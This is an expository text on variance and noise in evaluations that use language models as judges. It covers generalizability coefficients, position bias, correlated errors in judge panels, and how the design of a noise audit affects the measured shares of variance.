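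Treating the model and prompt as fixed doesn't change any rating, but it changes which differences count as error. This becomes a problem when a study uses one model and one prompt but draws conclusions about language models in general. Both are fixed in its data, whatever the researcher intended.

### Predicting the error of a planned measurement

A decision study uses variance components estimated from one dataset to predict how much error a planned measurement would have. Kishore demonstrates one in a November 2026 tutorial, using the same simulated ratings from three models, four wordings and five runs.

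Researchers usually check whether a configuration agrees with itself. Across the five runs, each of the 12 configurations had a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.91 and 0.94, which most researchers would consider excellent. But the generalizability coefficient for one rating from one configuration was only 0.74. This coefficient is the variance from real differences between texts, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance from errors that can change the texts' order.

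The two figures differ because they classify one quantity differently. The interactions of the text with the model, with the wording and with both have a total variance of 0.278. Every run of a configuration contains the same interactions, so a comparison between runs counts them as real differences between texts:

$$\frac{1.089+0.278}{1.089+0.278+0.108} = 0.93$$

Here 1.089 is the variance between texts and 0.108 the variance between runs. If another researcher might reasonably have used a different model or wording, the 0.278 is error and belongs only in the denominator:

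$$\frac{1.089}{1.089+0.278+0.108} = 0.74$$

To plan a better measurement, divide each component by the number of values averaged. With $n_q$ wordings, $n_m$ models and $n_r$ runs of each combination, the noise² left in the average is

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_{cq}^2}{n_q}+\frac{\sigma_m^2+\sigma_{cm}^2}{n_m}+\frac{\sigma_{mq}^2+\sigma_{cmq}^2}{n_q n_m}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{n_q n_m n_r}$$

The subscripts are *c* for the case, *m* for the model, *q* for the wording and *r* for the run. The table lists Kishore's coefficients next to the noise² calculated from this formula.

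| Wordings × models × runs | Calls per text | Generalizability | Noise² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.525 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.439 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.305 |
| 1 × 3 × 1 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.245 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.215 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.119 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.112 |

Running one configuration five times helps less than running three models once each, and costs more. Even unlimited runs would raise the coefficient only to 0.80 and leave a noise² of 0.417. Once the team settles on that configuration, the 0.417 changes from noise into the configuration's expected squared bias plus its case-specific error, measured against the average of all acceptable models and wordings.

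The noise² column includes differences in average marks. The coefficient excludes them because they don't change the order of the texts, but they matter if there is a pass mark. For one rating, the version of the coefficient that includes them is 0.67.

Adding models helps most here because Kishore made the interaction between text and model the largest source of error. With real data, adding something else could help more, although Messing's safety audit points the same way. For the 141 answers, Messing projects that using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each would reduce the standard error of the safety rate by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using all five wordings, all three judges and eight runs would reduce it only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

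Messing also shows that collecting more data with a single configuration can make confidence intervals less reliable. Using matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, Messing computed 95% confidence intervals from one judge and one prompt, then checked whether they contained the average of all 15 combinations of judge and prompt. They did about 95% of the time with 100 matches, as they should, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. The extra matches narrowed the intervals around that configuration's own average, which differed from the average of all 15.

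### Repeatable judges with strong biases

Teams often trust a judge because it gives the same answer twice, which is even weaker evidence of accuracy than a confidence interval. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested how well this consistency indicates accuracy. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models in March and April 2026, at temperature zero and with stored replies switched off.

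They measured repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha between runs. To measure position bias, they showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders. A judge with no position preference would pick the first answer half the time, so position bias is how far the judge's actual rate of picking the first answer is from one half.

| Judge | Repeatability on MT-Bench | Position bias on MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
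| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge and also had the strongest position bias. On JudgeBench, where the answers are objectively right or wrong, swapping the order of the two answers changed 37% of its verdicts. Repeatability doesn't cause bias, as the last two rows show. Eight of the 17 judges tested for repeatability scored above 0.95, and only two of those eight had a position bias above 0.10. But you can't tell those two from the other six by repeating runs.

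Norman and colleagues used one prompt template and suppressed or limited built-in reasoning in models that have it, so their figures may not hold for the same models with reasoning on.

A team can also fix or vary the order of the answers. Suppose two chatbots are equally good and the judge picks the first answer 69% of the time. If one chatbot's answer always comes first, that chatbot wins 69% of the comparisons, however many questions the test has. If the order is random, each chatbot wins about half, and the judge's preference only adds noise that shrinks over many questions. One standard way of loading the benchmark RewardBench puts the better answer first in every pair. A judge that always picked the first answer would score 100% there, so Norman and colleagues shuffled the order.

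### Errors that averaging leaves alone

Varying the order of the answers cancels the preference for first place because each answer benefits from it equally often. Using different models helps only if their errors differ. Kishore built a preference for long answers into all three simulated models but not into the simulated human raters. For each standard deviation of length, about 9.5 words, the models' marks rose 0.23 points relative to the human marks.

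Averaging four wordings and three models lowers the noise² from 0.525 to 0.119, but the length preference still contributes a squared error of about 0.05 (0.23²). The usual comparisons with people did not reveal this preference, because the averaged marks correlated 0.88 with the average human mark and the models' and people's mean marks were almost equal. The preference also raises the generalizability coefficient, because it increases the variance between texts. That variance was 1.089 for the models and 0.871 for the people, and the length preference is large enough to explain almost all of the difference.

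Kishore found the problem by checking whether the gap between model and human marks grew with length. This check requires human marks and a suspicion that length matters.

Real model judges may not favor longer answers. Norman and colleagues found that, for all 21 models, the correlation between verdicts and the difference in the answers' lengths was below 0.011. But their measure doesn't compare the models with people, so it can't rule out that a model rewards length more than a human rater would.

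Preferences for a position occur across models. *BayesJudge* (2026) had three models compare summaries in both orders. When a model chose the same position in both orders, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second 794 times and the first once, GPT-4o-mini 273 and 27 times, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 68 and 38 times. Averaging the three would produce a milder preference for the second position. Showing each pair in both orders addresses the preference directly.

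The formula for averaging correlated repeats also applies to different judges whose errors have equal variance. As the number of judges *n* grows, the share of the error variance left in their average approaches $\rho$, now the average correlation between their errors. That share is the shared case error, which averaging can't remove. The number of independent judges who would reduce the variance as much as the panel does is

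$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) calculated this number for panels that had to pick the better of two responses. These are their results on 400 pairs from RewardBench.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of the majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
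| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Eleven models, large and small | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from different companies, yet they shared more of their errors than the small models did. They also made far fewer errors. The panel of eleven contained more independent information than the three but was slightly less accurate, because the small models' votes counted equally. On a second dataset, which covered safety, the panel of eleven was more accurate than the three (71.3% against 68.0%). Hossain and colleagues warn that the number of equivalent judges doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

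Changing the prompt style did little to make the judges' errors independent. On RewardBench, judges with the same prompt style shared no more of their errors than judges with different styles.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding any number of similar models would raise that to at most about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model, Qwen3-32B. On two other datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Giving more accurate models more weight barely helped.

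Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only about 2.7 independent judges.

The best model is a demanding comparison, because nobody knows which model is best without a set of correct answers. Kohli's published error rates give the nine models an average accuracy of 67.5%, so the panel did 4.5 points better than a model picked at random would on average. Messing found something similar on Chatbot Arena, where averaging three judges and five prompts raised agreement with individual human votes from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges rated answers from 1 to 5. When they chose between two answers, agreement rose only from 68.3% to 69.6%. So panels seem to help much more when a team doesn't know which of its judges is best.

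### One judge or several

The best argument for a single configuration is equal treatment. Two pupils who hand in the same essay get the same mark, apart from variation between runs. If the school picks a configuration at random for each essay, it adds something like the lottery that Kahneman described, in which the length of a prison sentence depends partly on chance.

A single judge's errors are also easier to find. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when employers all use the same hiring algorithm, because every outcome then depends on one ranking rather than on many rankings and the order in which firms hire.

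In the two-judge table, an organisation that uses only A and checks a sample against the true values will find that A is 1 too low on average. Adding 1 to every judgment lowers the MSE from 4.25 to 3.25, and learning A's error on each type of case could lower it to 1. If cases were randomly assigned to the two judges, the organisation would find an average error of zero and nothing to correct, unless it had recorded which judge handled which case. Correction requires true values or trusted human marks, while averaging can reduce error without them.

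Equal treatment also means misjudging the same people every time. With A alone, anyone whose case resembles case 1 gets a mark 2.5 too low on average, and handing in the work again doesn't help. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) argues that everyone with a claim to a scarce good should have some chance of getting it, which a fixed ranking denies to those at the bottom.

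Hedden and Raghavan aren't persuaded. If the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm leaves as many people without a job as several different algorithms would, and they doubt that fairness requires a lottery among people with unequal claims. Their reply is weaker where places aren't limited. They accept that if every employer hired anyone above a fixed score, a candidate would have a better chance with several algorithms. Essay marking is closer to this second case, since one pupil's pass doesn't normally prevent another's.

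Several judges can also make better decisions overall than one judge who is more accurate than any of them. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that this can happen when two firms take turns, in random order, hiring from the same candidates. Each firm does better by using a more accurate shared algorithm, whatever the other does, yet the two people hired may be better on average if each firm uses its own algorithm. The firms' own algorithms make independent errors in this model. Language models share many errors, so the gain from using several of them should be smaller.

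If a fixed panel of three configurations judges every essay and the school averages their marks, all pupils face the same procedure and the errors that differ between configurations partly cancel. Hedden and Raghavan similarly conclude that in hiring, combining several algorithms into one can match or beat using them separately, though they are unsure whether that is practical. It should be easier with language models, because one organisation can buy access to several without needing competing firms to cooperate. The school still needs to check the panel against trusted marks, because averaging doesn't remove the errors that the configurations share.

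Rotation requires fewer judgments, only one per case. Zhu and colleagues proposed it for benchmarks, where the judges' offsets cancel in a chatbot's total score. It would work badly for a school, because each essay's mark would still depend on which judge happened to grade it.

A school that can pay for only one judgment per essay would do better to test several configurations on essays with trusted marks and keep the most accurate one. On Kohli's first dataset, the best model came within 0.2 points of the whole panel with a ninth of the calls, though this result is slightly inflated because the model was chosen on the same items used to score it.

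## How the measured shares depend on the cases, the scale and the conditions sampled

Anyone deciding whether to add more models, wordings or runs needs to know how much noise each one causes. In Messing's safety audit, the interaction between wordings and cases accounted for about 4% of the variance. Because this figure is a ratio, it depends on the 141 answers, five wordings and three models used to calculate it. With other cases or another scale, it could be very different even if the same models behaved the same way.

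### What the total includes

A noise audit leaves the variance between cases out of the total, but Messing includes it. In the safety data, differences between cases make up 22.1% of the variance and noise makes up the other 77.9%. The wording-by-case interaction is 4.0% of the total variance, and therefore 5.1% of the noise (4.0/77.9).

The correction matters more when the cases differ a lot. The table also shows the correction for Messing's political ratings and for a third test, in which three models answered 200 MMLU questions under five wordings and a program checked whether they picked the right option.

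| Messing's test | Variance between cases | Wording-by-case interaction, share of total | Wording-by-case interaction, share of noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety verdicts | 22.1% | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| Political ratings from 1 to 5 | 72.4% | 2.8% | about 10% |
| MMLU questions | 49.6% | 7.6% | 15% |

This interaction makes up a smaller share of the total for the political ratings than for the safety verdicts, but its share of the noise is about twice as large.

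The percentage also depends on which effects of wording are included. Messing calls prompt sensitivity on MMLU negligible, at 0.5% of the variance, but that figure covers only the main effect of wording. Wording accounts for 9.6% of the total variance and 19% of the noise when its interactions with question and with model are added.

It is reasonable to leave case variance in the total when the aim is to compare models' test scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that answer the same 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Even if each model always gave the same answer to the same question, a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse their order, because the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 5.

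Wang therefore splits the variance of a model's scores in two, as *Brittlebench* does, but uses repeated runs instead of altered versions of each question. Data variance arises because some questions are harder than others, and prediction variance because the model gives different answers to the same question. If the model has a chance $p_i$ of answering question *i* correctly, and these chances average $\bar{p}$ over *N* questions, then

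$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-\bar{p})^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$$

The left side is the total variance. On the right, the first term is the data variance and the second is the prediction variance.

Suppose a model at a high temperature gets one question right 80% of the time and another 40%. The data variance is 0.04 and the prediction variance is 0.20, or 83% of the total. At a low temperature, the model gets the first question right every time and the second 20% of the time. Its average accuracy is still 60% and the total variance is still 0.24, but the prediction variance falls to 0.08, a third of the total.

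Wang found a similar reversal on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Prediction noise was larger than data noise at temperature 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while total noise stayed about the same.

Those results concern the difference between two models' scores on the same questions, and taking a difference changes the shares again. Models of similar ability tend to do badly on the same questions, so much of the data variance cancels when we subtract one score from the other, while the two prediction variances add. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang found that the standard error of these differences from prediction noise was about twice that from data noise, so prediction noise made up about 80% of the variance.

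Data variance includes the model's stable pattern noise, so it isn't quite the same as the case variance that a noise audit removes. If only one model takes the test, nobody can tell which questions are hard for every model and which are hard only for this one.

### Probabilities and log odds

In Messing's safety data, the interaction between judge and case accounts for 44% of the variance on the probability scale and 87% on the logit scale. The logit scale measures log odds. If *p* is the chance that a judge calls an answer safe, the log odds are

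$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Statisticians often use log odds for yes/no data because probabilities stop at 0 and 1, while log odds have no limits. The larger of two differences in probability can be the smaller one in log odds.

| Chance of "safe" from two judges | Difference in percentage points | Difference in log odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% and 60% | 10 | 0.41 |
| 90% and 99% | 9 | 2.40 |
| 99% and 99.9% | 0.9 | 2.31 |

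About 94% of the verdicts in Messing's data were "safe", so many of the probabilities lie near one end of the scale, where log odds magnify small differences. Messing attributes the higher figure to this.

The two analyses also treat repeated calls differently. On the probability scale, Messing estimated the variance between repeats from the data, at 28.5% of the total. The logit analysis fixes this variance at π²/3, about 3.3, which was 1.8% of the total. The logit shares imply that the judge-by-case interaction has a standard deviation of about 12.6 in log odds. A shift of that size takes a judge from a 50% chance of saying "safe" to more than 99.999%.

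The estimate is probably so extreme because the judges usually gave the same verdict each time they assessed a case. Each judge assessed each case 120 times, and if all 120 verdicts are "safe", the data place no upper limit on that judge's log odds of a "safe" verdict on that case. So the 87% partly reflects how rarely a judge's verdict on a case varied, as well as how much the judges disagreed with each other.

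The choice of scale matters less for this interaction when the verdicts are more evenly divided. When the judges chose between two political answers, the interaction accounted for 37.8% of the variance on the probability scale and 37.5% on the logit scale. But the share for cases within a topic nearly doubled, from 16.7% on the probability scale to 33.0% on the logit scale.

The probability scale suits a noise audit better because the error equation uses squared errors in the verdicts themselves. Messing prefers it because the formula for averaging several judges also needs variances on that scale. But Messing warns that the percentages don't carry over to a test with a different proportion of safe answers.

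The way judges are asked to mark can change the shares too. Anand had eight models judge the same chatbots on the same 33 MT-Bench questions in two ways. With a general scale from 0 to 5, real differences between the chatbots accounted for 4.8% of the variance. When the models used the benchmark's own instructions, a scale from 1 to 10 and reference answers for some subjects, the share was 8.4%. All three changed together, so the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered.

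### Which cases, wordings and models are in the sample

The more alike the cases are, the larger the share of variance that comes from noise. Yagubyan chose pairs of strong answers, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Because the answers differed so little in quality, even modest scatter between runs accounts for much of the variance. Adding some very poor answers would shrink that share without making the judges more consistent. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found 10 to 100 times less variance between cases on MindEval than on MT-Bench, because every MindEval conversation uses the same criteria and only the simulated user changes.

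Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, reports an extreme example. The study counts the brands that models name when someone asks them the same question repeatedly. Its measure of reliability compares the variance between questions with the variance left after averaging *n* runs:

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}+\sigma^2_{\text{run}}/n}$$

With five runs, reliability was 0.96 across 250 different questions but only 0.27 across five versions of one question about gifts. These figures imply that the run-to-run variance was about a fifth of the variance between questions in the first dataset, but more than 13 times the variance between versions in the second. To reach a reliability of 0.80, a researcher would need one run per question in the first dataset and about 54 runs per version in the second.

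The figure of 54 is very rough because the 95% interval for the 0.27 is 0 to 0.52, and Żatuchin declines to recommend a number of runs from those data. The two datasets also counted brands differently, so the choice of questions may not explain the whole gap.

Sampling similarly worded prompts underestimates prompt variance, just as sampling similar cases underestimates case variance. Messing had Claude Opus 4.6 rephrase a single instruction and regards the resulting estimate as a lower bound, because researchers writing their own prompts would probably produce more varied wordings.

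Using only a few wordings also makes the estimate imprecise. Kishore's simulated data contain four wordings, and the estimated variance of their main effect is 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. If the other components stay at their estimates, this effect could account for 1% to 39% of the total variance. The 7,200 ratings give a narrow interval for run-to-run variance, 0.104 to 0.112, but they don't make the wording estimate more precise because they cover only four wordings. Kishore suggests using six to ten wordings, since they are easy to add. Suitable models are harder to find, and with only three, the interval for the variance between models is even wider.

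A single unusual condition can also account for most of a share. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) revises an earlier analysis of 12,933 answers collected for 20 brands in eight languages. An automatic classifier labelled each answer positive, neutral or negative. Positive answers scored the classifier's confidence, negative answers scored minus that confidence, and neutral answers scored zero.

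The language of the question accounted for 26.49% of the variance in these scores. Without the English answers, it accounted for 5.07%. When any one of the other seven languages was left out instead, the share was between 26.81% and 27.97%.

Removing the English answers also cut the total variance by 65%, so the difference between 26.49% and 5.07% can't simply be attributed to English. The share of variance between brands, for example, rose from 1.46% to 2.23%, although the variance itself fell by 47%. Readers can see this only because Żatuchin published the variances along with the percentages.

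### Variance from the scorer

English may stand out because of the classifier, which labelled 36.48% of the English answers negative but only 0.68% of the others. Its developers trained it to detect sentiment using tweets in eight languages, and English is the only one of them in the brand study. The classifier also doesn't account for which brand an answer is supposed to be about, so criticism of a competitor could make the score negative. Without human labels for comparison, Żatuchin can't tell whether the English answers are more critical or the classifier scores similar answers differently across languages.

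Simple scoring rules can create apparent prompt sensitivity. Suppose a program accepts only answers of the form "Answer: B". If a model writes that under one wording and "B is correct" under another, the program will mark the same choice right once and wrong once. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compares rule-based scoring with scoring by a language model, and finds that accuracy varied significantly more between wordings under the rules. Average accuracy was also higher with the language model, which suggests that the rules missed valid answers. A lenient grader would also raise accuracy, but sensitivity was low under well-designed rules too, so rigid rules seem the better explanation.

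A language model used as a grader adds noise of its own. Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) measured this noise separately in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*. They asked three commercial AI systems 120 questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files and collected three complete sets of answers from each. A panel of three language models then graded every set three times, checking the answers against 5,414 claims. The table gives the standard deviation of the overall score in percentage points.

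| System | Between sets of answers | Between gradings of the same answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37 | 0.18 |

A researcher who graded each set only once would attribute all the variation between sets to the system that wrote the answers. By these figures, the graders account for about 10% of that variance for GPT-5.5 and over a quarter for Claude. Both percentages are rough because they are based on three sets of answers per system.

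Shaik and colleagues used the same panel throughout, so regrading the same answers measures only the graders' occasion noise. But the graders also disagreed with one another. Depending on which grader they left out, the other two matched the full panel's verdict on 78% to 89% of the claims, and Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed stricter than the others. Changing the panel might therefore alter the scores much more than regrading, as Dalerci and colleagues found when they replaced a single grader.

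### The smallest design that separates the components

To separate all the components of noise, an auditor needs several cases, models and wordings, and every model has to judge every case under every wording. Each combination also has to be run more than once on each of several dates. The minimum is two cases, two models, two wordings, two dates and two runs per date, which makes 32 judgments. Measuring bias and shared case error would also require true values. The table shows what happens if the auditor drops one element and keeps the rest.

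| Element dropped | What the auditor can no longer measure | Where the effect ends up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several cases | Pattern noise | It looks like level noise |
| Several models | Differences between models in level and pattern | In the overall average and the variance between cases |
| Several wordings | Differences between wordings in level and pattern | In the overall average, the variance between cases and the differences between models |
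| Every model using every wording | The separate effects of model and wording | In the differences between configurations |
| Repeated runs | Run-to-run variance | It merges with changes between dates that affect particular cases |
| Repeated dates | Changes over time | They look like lasting properties of a model or wording |

The plastic bottle study illustrates the first row, because all its prompts asked about the same object. The row for repeated runs applies when the auditor still has several dates. With only one date and one run of each combination, run-to-run variance cannot be separated from the three-way interaction of case, model and wording. Anand used three runs to avoid this problem. Recording the identifier that comes with each reply is also useful, because Anand noticed the stored copies by checking these identifiers.

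Repeated dates are the easiest of these elements to overlook. *The Dice Roll Method* treats change over time as a separate component, to allow for unannounced model updates. Auditors should run the same cases several times on each date, so that a change in the average can't come from easier or harder cases. Two dates can be enough to show that a model has changed, but not to estimate how much its answers usually vary over time.

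When a separate program or model scores the answers, the auditor should have a second scorer check some of them. If the scorer is a language model, it should also grade some answers more than once.

The minimum of 32 judgments is enough to separate the components but too few to estimate any of them well. For usable estimates, Messing recommends at least 30 cases, three wordings and five runs, with a second judge for at least some of the cases. If both judges assess everything on two dates, that would take 1,800 calls and cost under $10 at the prices Messing paid.

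Messing tested a small pilot that used 30 cases and three wordings from the larger political study. The pilot ranked the main sources of variance correctly for both the ratings and the choices between two answers. It predicted the variance of the full study's average to within 5.8% for the choices but underestimated it by 25.5% for the ratings. The pilot's cases came from the full study, so the errors could be larger with new cases.
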